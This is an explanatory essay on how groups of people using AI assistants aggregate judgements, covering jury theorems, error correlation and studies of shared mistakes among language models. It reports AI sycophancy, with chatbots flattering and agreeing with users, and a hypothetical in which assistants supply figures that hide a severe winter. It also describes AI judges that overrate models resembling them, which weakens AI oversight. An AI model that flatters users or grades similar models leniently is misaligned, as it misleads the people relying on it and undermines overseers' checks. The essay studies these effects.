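# How Networks of People and AI Assistants Fail

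## What it means for a network of people and AI tools to fail

Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems or judge correctly, which can be greater or smaller than that of its members. Juries, electorates and stock markets all depend on it, and all need aggregation, a rule that turns many judgements into one, such as a vote, an average or a market price. Since at least the eighteenth century, scholars have studied when such groups judge well. Many members of these groups now consult an AI assistant before reaching a judgement. Most current assistants run on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions and carry out tasks.

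A single assistant can have a very large number of users. OpenAI's ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion a week in December 2026, according to Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026). The number of people may be somewhat lower. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges in its own research that one person with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once. Few of these people think of themselves as a group, but people can form a group in the relevant sense without knowing it. James Surowiecki (2010), a journalist whose book *The Wisdom of Crowds* (2004) popularised the subject, explained in an interview that bettors at a racetrack count as a crowd because their bets together set the odds.

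### A hundred analysts

Suppose a health service asks a hundred analysts how many flu patients its hospitals will admit next winter. Each analyst makes a rough estimate, describes the problem to an AI assistant, reads the reply and revises the estimate. The analysts then send their figures to a planner, who averages them and orders beds to match. The network consists of the analysts, their assistants, any contact between the analysts, the planner's averaging, and the records everyone uses, and a failure can start in any of these parts.

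The assistant may give low figures because its training data cover mostly mild winters. This hardly changes the planner's average if only one analyst uses the assistant, but if all hundred do, every figure has the same shortfall, and so does the average. The effect is much the same if the analysts use different assistants whose training data have the same gap. Researchers call it a monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same AI system or on very similar ones. The word comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a field of genetically identical plants.

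People can use even a sound assistant badly. An analyst may know that one seaside town fills with elderly visitors every January, but drop the point because the assistant's reply seemed thorough and didn't mention it. Another may phrase a question so that the assistant repeats the analyst's initial guess, and become more confident without learning anything new.

The analysts are also in contact with each other. If the first ten to finish post their estimates on a shared page, the other ninety may shift towards those figures. The planner's hundred estimates would then reflect far fewer than a hundred independent opinions.

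The network can also fail because it averages the estimates. If one analyst types 100,000 instead of 1,000, the average rises by 990 patients, even though the other 99 analysts made no mistake. The median, the middle value when the estimates are sorted, would barely change.

Damage to shared knowledge would take longer to appear, and nobody would notice it from a single winter's forecast. Good forecasts of flu admissions depend on reports from ward managers and local epidemiologists. If analysts stop reading those reports because an assistant answers faster, their writers may stop producing them, and some years later both the analysts and the assistant will be working from outdated information.

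### Better members, worse group

A faulty component sometimes causes a faulty result, but a group can also get worse even when every member of it improves. We can show how this happens with simple arithmetic.

Suppose the hospitals will admit 1,000 patients. Without AI, fifty analysts estimate 800 and fifty estimate 1,200, so everyone is wrong by 200 but the average is right. Then they all get an assistant whose answer is 900, and each analyst moves halfway towards it. The low estimates rise to 850 and the high ones fall to 1,050. The low group is now wrong by 150 and the high group by 50, so every analyst has good reason to be pleased with the tool. But the planner's average is now 950, and the hospitals have planned for fifty patients too few.

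Before the analysts used the assistant, the errors of the two halves cancelled out. Afterwards, every estimate contained a share of the same shortfall, with no opposite error to offset it. In this example, the new average is always midway between the old average and the assistant's answer, so the planner is sure to gain if the assistant is closer to the truth than the unaided group's average was. An individual analyst gains more easily, because the assistant only has to be closer than that one person. An assistant can easily be more accurate than a single analyst but less accurate than the unaided group's average.

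These numbers are invented, and they make the unaided group look more accurate than it would usually be, because real errors seldom balance so neatly. If all hundred analysts had started too low, with an average of 850, the same assistant would have raised the average to 875 and helped the planner. Whether shared advice does harm depends on how its errors compare with those the group's members already had in common.

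Whether the loss is visible also depends on the comparison. In the example, the group's average of 950 is off by 50, while the typical analyst is now off by 100. Anyone who compared the two would conclude that averaging was working. The loss is visible only when the average is compared with what the same people would have produced without the assistant, and an organisation that has already given everyone the tool may not have that figure.

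In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found both features of this example in a large experiment with real people. They gave 1,500 participants ten decisions each, from a set of thirty that included forecasting the stock market, updating a belief on new evidence and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they leaned. The experimenters then randomly assigned them to chat with an AI model or to decide without it. In the tasks that had a correct answer, the standard chat improved accuracy modestly, by 0.12 standard deviations. Across all the tasks, it also brought people who had leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations.

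That convergence was surprising because chatbots tend to be sycophantic, meaning that they flatter users and agree with them. The model's replies contained 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. When Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, 82.3% expected the chats to push people further apart. Even experts, then, can misjudge how an assistant changes the spread of opinion in a group. Convergence on the right answer would not harm a planner, but the experiment does not show how a group's accuracy changes, because it measured individual choices and the gaps between them and did not test an average.

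A group can also lose things other than accuracy, such as the variety of its ideas. If the health service asked its analysts for a hundred different ways to keep flu patients out of hospital and got a hundred competent versions of one idea, the result would be disappointing even if each version looked good alone.

A network can also end up serving the wrong purpose. Alignment usually refers to how well an AI system does what the people it serves or affects want, but that system can be a whole network. Suppose the health service rates analysts by how close they stay to the consensus. Each analyst asks an assistant for a figure that won't stand out, and each assistant supplies one. Every assistant does what its user wants, but the network fails the patients and the planner, who hoped someone would warn of a severe winter and gets no warning.

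### Galton's ox

The best-known case of a group judging well comes from a livestock show in Plymouth, England. Visitors paid sixpence for a card on which they guessed what a fat ox would weigh after it was slaughtered and dressed, and the best guesses won prizes. The statistician Francis Galton later borrowed the cards and reported the results in *Vox Populi* (Galton, 1907). Thirteen cards were defective or illegible, which left 787. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, less than one per cent above the actual dressed weight of 1,198 pounds. Galton thought this result was more to the credit of democratic judgement than one might have expected.

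The published figures contain small errors. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked the worksheets and found that the median guess was 1,208 pounds and the ox weighed 1,197. Galton had also calculated the mean, after a reader's letter prompted him to, and it was 1,197 pounds, exactly the weight of the ox. Only one of the 787 competitors guessed that weight, and about half missed it by 35 pounds or more.

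The mean's perfect accuracy was partly luck. More people guessed too high than too low (434 against 352, going by the winning card's place in the order), which is why the median was eleven pounds over. But the low guesses missed by more, so the errors cancelled out in the mean. Wallis notes that discarding the most extreme guesses from both ends, a common precaution, would have made the mean less accurate. Galton preferred the median on democratic grounds, since a majority of voters would reject any other figure as too high or too low. The mean was more accurate at Plymouth, but the median would have been better for the planner with the mistyped estimate, and a single contest can't show which rule is better in general.

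Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, disputed Galton's assumption that the average competitor was about as fit to judge an ox as the average voter is to judge most political issues. Perry-Coste argued that the great majority of entrants in such contests were probably butchers, farmers and others who worked with cattle and had to estimate the meat on a living animal as part of their business. Perry-Coste knew similar competitions in Cornwall but had no count of the Plymouth crowd, and Galton's own description mentions both experts and people guided by "their own fancies". If Perry-Coste was right, the contest shows what averaging can do for people who already know a good deal, which is a narrower lesson than the one usually drawn from it.

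### Surowiecki's four conditions

Surowiecki opens his book with the ox, then asks what separates crowds that judge well from mobs and stock-market bubbles. He answers with four conditions, which a review in Publishers Weekly summarised as diversity of opinion, independence, decentralisation and a good method of aggregation. A shared AI assistant can affect all four, and it could help as well as harm.

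| Condition | What it requires | What a shared assistant might do |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity | Members hold different information, or read the same facts differently | Supply facts that some members lacked, or supply everyone with the same ones |
| Independence | The opinions of those around them do not determine what members think | Give people a source to consult other than their neighbours, or give them all one source to follow |
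| Decentralisation | Members can specialise and draw on local knowledge | Free time for local work, or draw people away from local sources |
| Aggregation | Some mechanism turns private judgements into a collective one | Combine more material than a human reader could, or leave out minority views in the process |

The Plymouth competition met these conditions well. The entrants drew on different experience to judge the animal, each filled in a separate card, and Galton aggregated the estimates afterwards. The fee discouraged joke entries, and the prize gave entrants a reason to judge carefully. Galton also wrote that the judgements were "uninfluenced by oratory", which comes close to what Surowiecki later meant by independence.

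The example of the hundred analysts shows a gap in the list. If each analyst works in a separate room and can't see anyone else's figures, they are independent in Surowiecki's sense, since nobody's opinion depends on a neighbour's. But if they all use the same assistant, their errors will still be correlated. Sharing an assistant also reduces diversity. Surowiecki wanted a diverse crowd "so that people are bringing different pieces of information to the table", and a hundred people with different careers and temperaments may bring few if they all looked the matter up in one place.

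The four conditions also don't require members to know something about the question. Perry-Coste raised this point, and the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 has such a requirement, that each voter be right more often than not. The conditions also give no quantities, which a planner needs because members of real groups are never wholly independent. The planner has to know how dependent members can be on one another before averaging their answers loses most of its value.

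### An old failure or a new one

People relied on shared sources long before they had AI. Neighbours read the same newspaper, students learned from the same textbook, and investors trusted the same credit ratings. When a source was wrong, the people who relied on it made the same mistake. On this view, shared AI is a new cause of an old failure, and the old remedies of consulting several sources and collecting people's estimates before they compare them should still work.

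The difference may be larger, for three reasons. An assistant replies to each user privately and tailors its wording to them, so two analysts who compare notes may mistake two versions of one answer for two opinions. Readers of the same newspaper are less likely to make this mistake. The same model may also serve flu forecasters, recruiters and fund managers in the same week, so its faults could link failures that used to be separate. Finally, its output enters the records that later users and models will draw on. Each of these has some precedent, so the difference may be only one of degree.

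It matters for alignment whether better assistants alone would repair the network. In the flu example, the planner would have had no complaint if the answer had been 1,000 instead of 900, and if assistants improve until their common errors are negligible, the accuracy problem mostly disappears. The case of the analysts who wanted a figure that would not stand out is harder, because an assistant that served each of them more skilfully would have hidden the severe winter more thoroughly. To fix that problem, the health service would have to change how it rates its analysts.

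## The conditions under which many judgements beat one

Mathematicians have worked out some of the quantities missing from Surowiecki's conditions. Some of their results concern majority votes on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a defendant is guilty, and others concern averages of numerical estimates, such as the analysts' figures for flu admissions. In both cases the simplest result assumes that members err independently, and it changes a great deal when they share errors.

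### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's theorem is about n voters who decide a yes-or-no question by majority. One answer is correct, and each voter picks it with the same probability p. Whether one voter is right has no bearing on whether another is. To find how often the majority is right, take each number of right votes k that would make a majority, work out its probability, and add the results. When n is odd, so that there are no ties:

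P(majority right) = sum, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n, of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. With eleven voters, the sum runs from k = 6 to k = 11. If each voter is right 70% of the time, it comes to about 92%. This is the group's independence benchmark, the accuracy it would have if its members erred independently.

When a group grows from one voter to three, each independently right 70% of the time, the two new voters change the outcome only if both disagree with the first. They correct a wrong decision with probability 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 14.7%, and overturn a right one with probability 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 6.3%. Accuracy rises by the difference, 8.4 points, from 70% to 78.4%. In a larger group, two extra voters can change the outcome only when a single vote separates the sides, and the same comparison then applies. Adding two voters therefore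 improves accuracy whenever p, each voter's chance of being right, is above one half.

When each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes the majority less accurate, because the new votes turn a right majority wrong more often than they turn a wrong one right. If voters are each right 45% of the time and vote independently, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 16% of the time.

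| Each voter is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 55% | 57% | 63% | 84% |
| 45% | 43% | 37% | 16% |
| 30% | 22% | 8% | under 0.1% |

Condorcet's theorem assumes that all voters are equally competent, but its result for very large groups doesn't depend on that. *Proving a distribution free generalization of Condorcet* (Owen, Grofman and Feld, 1989) showed that if votes are independent and average competence stays above one half, the majority's accuracy still tends to 100% as the group grows. In a small group, average competence can be a poor guide to the majority's accuracy. One of the paper's examples has three voters who are right 80% of the time and two who are always wrong. Average competence is 48%, but the majority is right 51.2% of the time, because it is right exactly when all three good voters are right.

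When members differ in competence, a larger group doesn't always decide better. If an expert who is right 90% of the time is joined by two colleagues who are each right 60% of the time, the majority of the three is right 79% of the time. That is better than their average of 70% but much worse than the expert alone. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats unequal competence as the main threat to the idea that larger bodies decide better. But a committee often can't tell who its expert is, and then the argument for a larger group is stronger.

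### The effective number of judgements

For averages, suppose that n people estimate the same quantity and that none of them leans consistently high or low. Each person's error has variance σ², which here is its average squared size. Any two people's errors have correlation ρ (rho), which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they move together perfectly. The variance of the group's average is then:

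σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

The formula comes from squaring the sum of the n errors and dividing by n². The squared sum contains n squares, each averaging σ², and n(n − 1) products of two people's errors, each averaging ρσ². If ρ is zero, the products average to zero and the variance is σ²/n, which a planner can make as small as desired by hiring more analysts. If ρ is positive, the products still contribute to the variance however many analysts there are.

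An average of m independent judgements would have variance σ²/m. Setting that equal to the variance above gives the effective number of judgements, meaning how many independent judgements would be as informative as the correlated ones at hand:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, established this equivalence and the associated upper bounds. As n grows, the effective number approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ.

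| Correlation of errors | 10 judges | 100 judges | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

So at ρ = 0.2, a hundred judges are worth about 4.8 independent ones, and no crowd is worth more than 5. The first ten judges provide most of that benefit. If each flu analyst typically misses by 200 patients, the average of a hundred analysts' estimates would miss by 20 if they were independent, but by 91 at ρ = 0.2.

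Human experts often agree much more closely than that. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its yearly advertising pages, and the average correlation between two forecasters was 0.60. Other studies they cite found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These numbers need careful interpretation because the formula above requires the correlation between errors, and good forecasters also agree when they are all close to the truth.

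In a model Hogarth published in 1978, the average of n people's judgements tracks the truth more closely than a typical individual's does, by a factor equal to the square root of n / [1 + (n − 1)r], where r is the average correlation between the judgements themselves. For the thirteen at *Time* that factor is 1.26, and adding more colleagues like them could not raise it above 1.29. Hogarth concluded that a planner who can add one more expert may do better with someone who disagrees with the rest than with the most accurate candidate.

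Broomell and Budescu also asked where such correlations come from. In their model, every expert sees the same cues, such as test results or past sales, and weighs them in their own way. The correlation between experts depends heavily on the correlation between the cues. When the cues all support the same conclusion, even experts with quite different methods reach similar answers. Random carelessness lowers the correlation between experts, so a low correlation doesn't by itself show that a panel is good.

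Because ρ measures only how errors vary together, the effective number also leaves out any error that is the same on every question, such as when a shared assistant makes every estimate too low by the same amount.

### What diversity does for an average

Correlation is a property of errors over many questions. On a single question, an exact identity connects the group's error to the spread of its guesses. Scott Page, a social scientist who studies diversity, made it well known as the diversity prediction theorem:

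squared error of the average = average squared error − diversity

Diversity here means the average squared distance of the guesses from their own mean. Suppose three people guess 80, 110 and 125 when the true value is 100. Their errors are −20, 10 and 25, so their average squared error is (400 + 100 + 625)/3 = 375. Their mean is 105, and the guesses differ from it by −25, 5 and 20, so diversity is (625 + 25 + 400)/3 = 350. The mean is off by 5, so its squared error is 25, which equals 375 − 350.

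In the proof, each person's error equals the error of the mean plus that person's distance from the mean. Squaring both sides and averaging over everyone gives the squared error of the mean plus the average squared distance from the mean. The cross term disappears because distances from a mean add up to zero. The proof doesn't depend on how people arrived at their guesses, and *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) notes that the guesses need not be independent.

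Changing the guesses to raise diversity can also raise the average squared error, so the identity doesn't mean that more diversity always reduces the group's error. If the third person guesses 185 instead of 125, diversity rises from 350 to 1,950, but the average squared error rises more, from 375 to 2,575, and the group's squared error goes from 25 to 625. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) criticises Page for arguing that large diversity implies small error, and gives a case in which diversity more than triples while the squared error becomes over forty times larger. Because the group's squared error can't be negative, the average squared error must be at least as large as the diversity. Diversity helps when the new guesses are wrong in the opposite direction to the old ones.

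*Wisdom of crowds* (2020) points out that the identity guarantees only that the crowd's squared error is no greater than the average of its members' squared errors. A second misreading is that the crowd beats most of its members. If four people guess 100, which is right, and a fifth guesses 150, the mean is 110. Its squared error is 100, compared with an average of 500 for the members, but four of the five members guessed better.

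The identity is more useful for following a change. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) applies it before and after people revise their opinions and takes the difference. The change in average individual error then equals the change in group error plus the change in diversity. In the earlier example of analysts who moved halfway towards an assistant's answer of 900, the average individual squared error fell by 27,500, because diversity fell by 30,000 while the group's squared error rose by 2,500. The analysts' average improvement therefore came entirely from their estimates moving closer together.

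### Votes with a common cause

A secret ballot doesn't make votes independent in Condorcet's sense, just as separate rooms didn't make the hundred analysts independent. The jurors may all have heard the same misleading witness or studied the same textbook. *Jury Theorems* calls such influences common causes and notes that they usually make votes positively correlated, since one juror's mistake is evidence that something misled the others too.

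The theorem's conclusion can hold even when voters' judgements are correlated. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) reviews thirty years of attempts to relax Condorcet's assumption of independence. Ladha proved in 1992 that the majority in a large group still tends towards certainty of being right if the average covariance between voters (correlation before rescaling) is small enough. Pivato extended this result to many other voting rules, provided that average covariance approaches zero as the group grows. A sparse social network can meet this condition even if neighbours influence each other strongly. Most pairs of people in a large population are not neighbours, so the average covariance over all pairs is tiny. But in one model of contagious opinion that Berg and Ladha studied, the group remains better than an individual without ever approaching certainty.

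When all voters consult the same source, their judgements become correlated. Boland and colleagues modelled this in 1989 with an opinion leader whom each voter copies with some probability, and the same model applies to an AI assistant. Suppose eleven voters are each right 70% of the time, the assistant is right 90% of the time, and each voter adopts its answer half the time. Individual accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, but the majority's accuracy falls from 92.2% to 91.2%. With 101 voters, the unaided majority is almost never wrong, while the assisted one is wrong about 10% of the time. When the assistant is wrong, each voter has only a 35% chance of being right, so adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely.

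If the voters copied the assistant only a quarter of the time, 52.5% of them would still be right on the questions it got wrong, and a large enough electorate would outvote it. As long as these voters copy less than about 29% of the time, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the electorate grows, even though every pair of voters stays correlated. An average has no such threshold, because any shared error moves it.

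In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) considered jurors who all see the same body of evidence and nothing else. Each juror is more likely than not to interpret it as an ideal observer would, so the majority of a large jury almost always reaches the ideal interpretation. That interpretation can still be wrong if the evidence is misleading, as when the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime. Dietrich and List proved that as the jury grows, the majority's accuracy converges to the probability that the evidence is not misleading, because adding jurors corrects mistakes in interpreting the evidence but not faults in the evidence itself.

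Votes are often independent once their common causes are held fixed, but then Condorcet's assumption of competence fails. People who are right 70% of the time overall may be right less than half the time when the evidence is misleading, and on those questions a large group is nearly always wrong. Suppose they are right 80% of the time on five questions in six, and 20% of the time on the sixth. Their overall accuracy is still 70%, but a majority vote of eleven is right 82.6% of the time, compared with 92.2% if each person were 70% accurate on every question. No group of any size gets above 83.3%, the share of questions that are not misleading. *Jury Theorems* describes this as a fundamental tension between independence and competence. It rejects Condorcet's conclusion that huge groups are infallible but keeps the more modest one that larger groups do better.

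### What is necessary and what only helps

The average of a group's judgements matches or beats its typical member on squared error without any special condition. It approaches the truth as the group grows only if the members' biases cancel and the average covariance of their errors shrinks to zero. A majority vote is reliable only if more than half the members are right on nearly every question, which a good overall record doesn't guarantee.

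People most often overstate the need for independence. It simplifies the arithmetic, but it is neither necessary nor the best case. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, found that a crowd gains most over its members when their judgements are as negatively correlated as possible, so that one tends to be high when another is low. They compare this to an investor who hedges. By the formula for the effective number, two judges whose errors correlate at −0.5 are equivalent to four independent ones. Large groups can't exploit this much, because a hundred people can't all err in opposite directions, and the lowest average correlation their errors can have is about −0.01.

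Positively correlated errors don't always make a majority less accurate. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) describes three advisers who are all right on 50% of questions, split two to one in favour of the right answer on 30%, and all wrong on 20%. Each adviser is right 70% of the time, and their errors are strongly correlated. Their majority is still right 80% of the time, compared with 78.4% for independent advisers. This is because they never split two to one in favour of the wrong answer, so no correct vote is outvoted. A single correlation coefficient therefore isn't enough to predict how well a small panel will perform.

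Unbiased members help too, but a crowd can be worth consulting without them. Davis-Stober and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people bet on sports after researchers gave them information that biased their predictions. The crowd did better than its individual members, although it was not particularly accurate. They also concluded that a weighted combination of judgements is almost always better than picking the best member, unless the group can identify that person with certainty. Both results compare a crowd with its own members, not with the same people before they were biased.

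### Visible dissent and the meaning of unanimity

Someone who consults a panel usually sees the votes before learning the truth, and may judge the panel by how far it agrees. Sasahara and colleagues asked how often a sound panel would look divided. They had in mind a person who puts one question to several AI models, but their result applies to any independent advisers who are right with the same probability p. They counted a panel as visibly split if at least two advisers were on each side. With q = 1 − p, and a panel of four or more:

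P(visible split) = 1 − qⁿ⁻¹(np + q) − pⁿ⁻¹(nq + p)

The two subtracted terms are the probabilities that at most one adviser is right and that at most one is wrong. Both shrink as the panel grows, so a split eventually becomes almost certain unless the advisers are perfect. If twenty advisers are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but they still split visibly on about 61% of questions.

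A larger panel is thus more likely to be right and also more likely to look divided. If each adviser is right at least 80% of the time, a correct majority is always more likely than a visible split. Below that accuracy, a split becomes more likely once the panel is big enough. This happens at 6 advisers if each is right 60% of the time, at 14 if 70%, and at 32 if 75%. The boundary is 80% because, in a large panel of n advisers who are each right with probability p and wrong with probability q, the chance of near-unanimity shrinks roughly as pⁿ and the chance of a wrong majority roughly as (2√(pq))ⁿ. These rates are equal when p = 4q, or p = 0.8. Most of these splits still have the right answer on the larger side, so reaching these panel sizes is not a reason to stop adding advisers.

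The margin of a vote affects how likely the majority is to be right. Fourteen independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 93.8% of the time, but after an 8–6 vote, the chance that the majority is right drops to 84.5%. Two advisers who agree would justify the same confidence, because only the difference between the sides matters. It is therefore reasonable to be less sure after a narrow vote, but a split alone is not a reason to dismiss the panel.

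Unanimity is harder to interpret, because advisers who share an error agree just as completely as advisers who are all right. Fourteen independent advisers at 70% would all be wrong about once in 20 million questions. Sasahara and colleagues simulated panels in which a hidden common factor influenced every adviser. At a correlation of 0.2 in the simulation's underlying scores, the whole panel was wrong about once in 2,000 questions, and at 0.5 about once in 66. Visible splits fell from 95% of questions to 82.5% at the lower correlation and 63% at the higher. A panel that disagrees less often than independence would predict may therefore be sharing errors, although easy questions also reduce disagreement. One audit they cite estimated that nine AI judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

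A small chance of shared failure can even make a unanimous panel more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose that on 1% of questions some common fault makes all fourteen advisers wrong, and that on the rest they err independently. Fourteen independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time are all right on only 0.7% of questions, so most unanimous answers come from the shared fault. Real panels also get easy questions that everyone answers correctly. If those make up 10% of the total, a unanimous panel is right about 91% of the time, and adding a thousand advisers of the same kind would not raise that figure.

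Dietrich and List found the same ceiling for juries. If guilt and innocence are equally likely before the trial, and the evidence points the right way nine times in ten whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, a unanimous verdict can't justify more than 90% confidence, however large the jury. A court that required 95% could not convict on the jury's vote.

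## Why different AI models make the same mistakes

AI models from different companies share many of their mistakes. Researchers found this by giving many models the same questions and comparing the wrong answers. They disagree about how much of the overlap comes from similarities between the models and how much from the difficulty of the questions. The overlap matters for planners who don't want a hundred analysts to depend on one assistant. They could ask the analysts to use assistants from different companies, but that would help only if the assistants made different mistakes.

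### Agreement on wrong answers

Two models that each answer 95% of questions correctly must agree on at least 90% of them, because they agree whenever both are right. To measure shared mistakes, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore looked only at questions that both models got wrong and counted how often the two picked the same wrong option.

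Most of the data came from two public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on a fixed set of multiple-choice questions. Stanford's leaderboard, Helm, had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions. Each question has three wrong options, so when two models both answered wrongly, they would have picked the same option a third of the time if they had chosen at random. They picked the same one 60% of the time on average. The other leaderboard, run by the company HuggingFace, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Random choice there would have produced 12.7% agreement, and the models averaged 42.3%.

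Kim and colleagues then fitted an equation to predict a pair's agreement from the models' traits. On Helm, it predicts about 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement rises to about 74%, while sharing a company adds only about 2 points. On HuggingFace, the same rise in accuracy adds 5 points, a shared company adds 7, and a shared base architecture (the underlying design) adds nearly 8. So more accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them.

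The chance rate of one third holds only if all wrong options are equally tempting, and they seldom are. Suppose one wrong option attracts 70% of all errors and the other two attract 15% each. Two models that err independently would then pick the same wrong option 53.5% of the time (0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15²), which is not far below 60%. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. Much of the gap between 33% and 60% could therefore come from questions in which one wrong option is especially tempting.

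### When one model checks another

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that also uses the questions models get right. They call it CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models give the same answer, worked out from the probability each assigns to every option. To find chance agreement, suppose the models give the right option average probabilities p₁ and p₂, and spread the rest evenly over the wrong ones. With k options per question, they would agree by chance with probability:

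p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (k − 1)

Two independent models that are each right 70% of the time on four-option questions would be expected to agree on 52% of them, with 49% from both being right and 3% from both choosing the same wrong answer. If they agree on 76%, which is halfway between 52% and 100%, CAPA is 0.5. A score of zero means that two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. Unlike CAPA, an older measure called error consistency counted two wrong models as agreeing even when they gave different wrong answers.

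Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to AI judges, models that grade the answers of other models. Developers use them because human graders are slow and expensive. Without an answer key, nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions. The models also answered the questions in multiple-choice form, which showed their true accuracy. One judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, marked a much smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B as 67%. On the multiple-choice version, the small Qwen model scored 41% and Llama 51%.

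The pattern extended beyond models of the same family. Every judge tended to give higher grades to models with greater CAPA similarity to it, with an average correlation of 0.84. This is partly justified, since accurate models tend to resemble an accurate judge and also deserve higher grades. When Goel and colleagues held the graded model's accuracy constant, the correlations for the nine judges fell to between 0.35 and 0.65.

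An AI judge can overrate another model without favouring it. Without an answer key, the judge relies on what it learned in training, so it accepts a wrong answer if both models learned the same falsehood. In a test of AI judges, Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the judge's own company. They understated the accuracy of stronger models, because a judge that gets a question wrong can't recognise the right answer. A developer who relies on such a judge is least likely to find out about mistakes that the judge and the graded model share, and using a judge from another company only partly solves the problem.

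Shared errors also limit what one model can learn from another. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The larger model improved most on tasks where the two had made different mistakes before training. The correlation between the similarity of their mistakes and the improvement was −0.85, which weakened to −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy between the models.

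"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups, as measured by CAPA, which adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. A stronger judge makes fewer mistakes, but if this trend continues, the models it grades will share a larger proportion of them.

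### What a panel of models is worth

People who vote also share errors, so it helps to compare models with people on the same task. *Wisdom from Diversity* (Abels and Lenaerts, 2025) makes this comparison using news headlines. Half were genuine, and the other half had their social groups swapped, so that a headline about men's finances, for example, became one about women's. People had already rated how likely each headline was to be real, and 18 language models then did the same.

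Abels and Lenaerts measured similarity with the Q-statistic, which compares two raters' records of right and wrong answers:

Q = (N₁₁N₀₀ − N₁₀N₀₁) / (N₁₁N₀₀ + N₁₀N₀₁)

N₁₁ is the number of headlines both raters got right, N₀₀ the number both got wrong, and N₁₀ and N₀₁ the numbers only one of them got right. The statistic, Q, is zero when the raters' errors are unrelated and 1 when one rater is never right where the other is wrong. Abels and Lenaerts found an average Q of 0.855 in groups of models and 0.387 in groups of people. Q tends to be further from zero than an ordinary correlation. If two raters are both right on 50 headlines out of 100, both wrong on 28, and split on 22, 11 each way, Q is 0.84 but the correlation between their errors is 0.54.

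Majority voting raised human accuracy from 55% to 61.1%, and model accuracy from 61% to 65.2%. The models gained less from voting but were still more accurate, so on this task diversity did not make up for weaker members. Groups that combined people with the strongest models did better than groups of models alone. Only a minority of the models showed a significant gender bias individually, but the models' combined answer did, because averaging removes the random variation that hides a small shared bias.

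In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) audited nine AI judges and estimated that together they equal about two independent votes. The judges were models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Kohli gave them 1,000 items from each of four tests. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses which of two hypotheses better fits a situation, and in RewardBench, which of two AI replies is better. Kohli then simulated judges that kept their individual error patterns but erred independently.

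| Test | Effective votes from nine judges | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors were independent, this would be expected on fewer than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent errors. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

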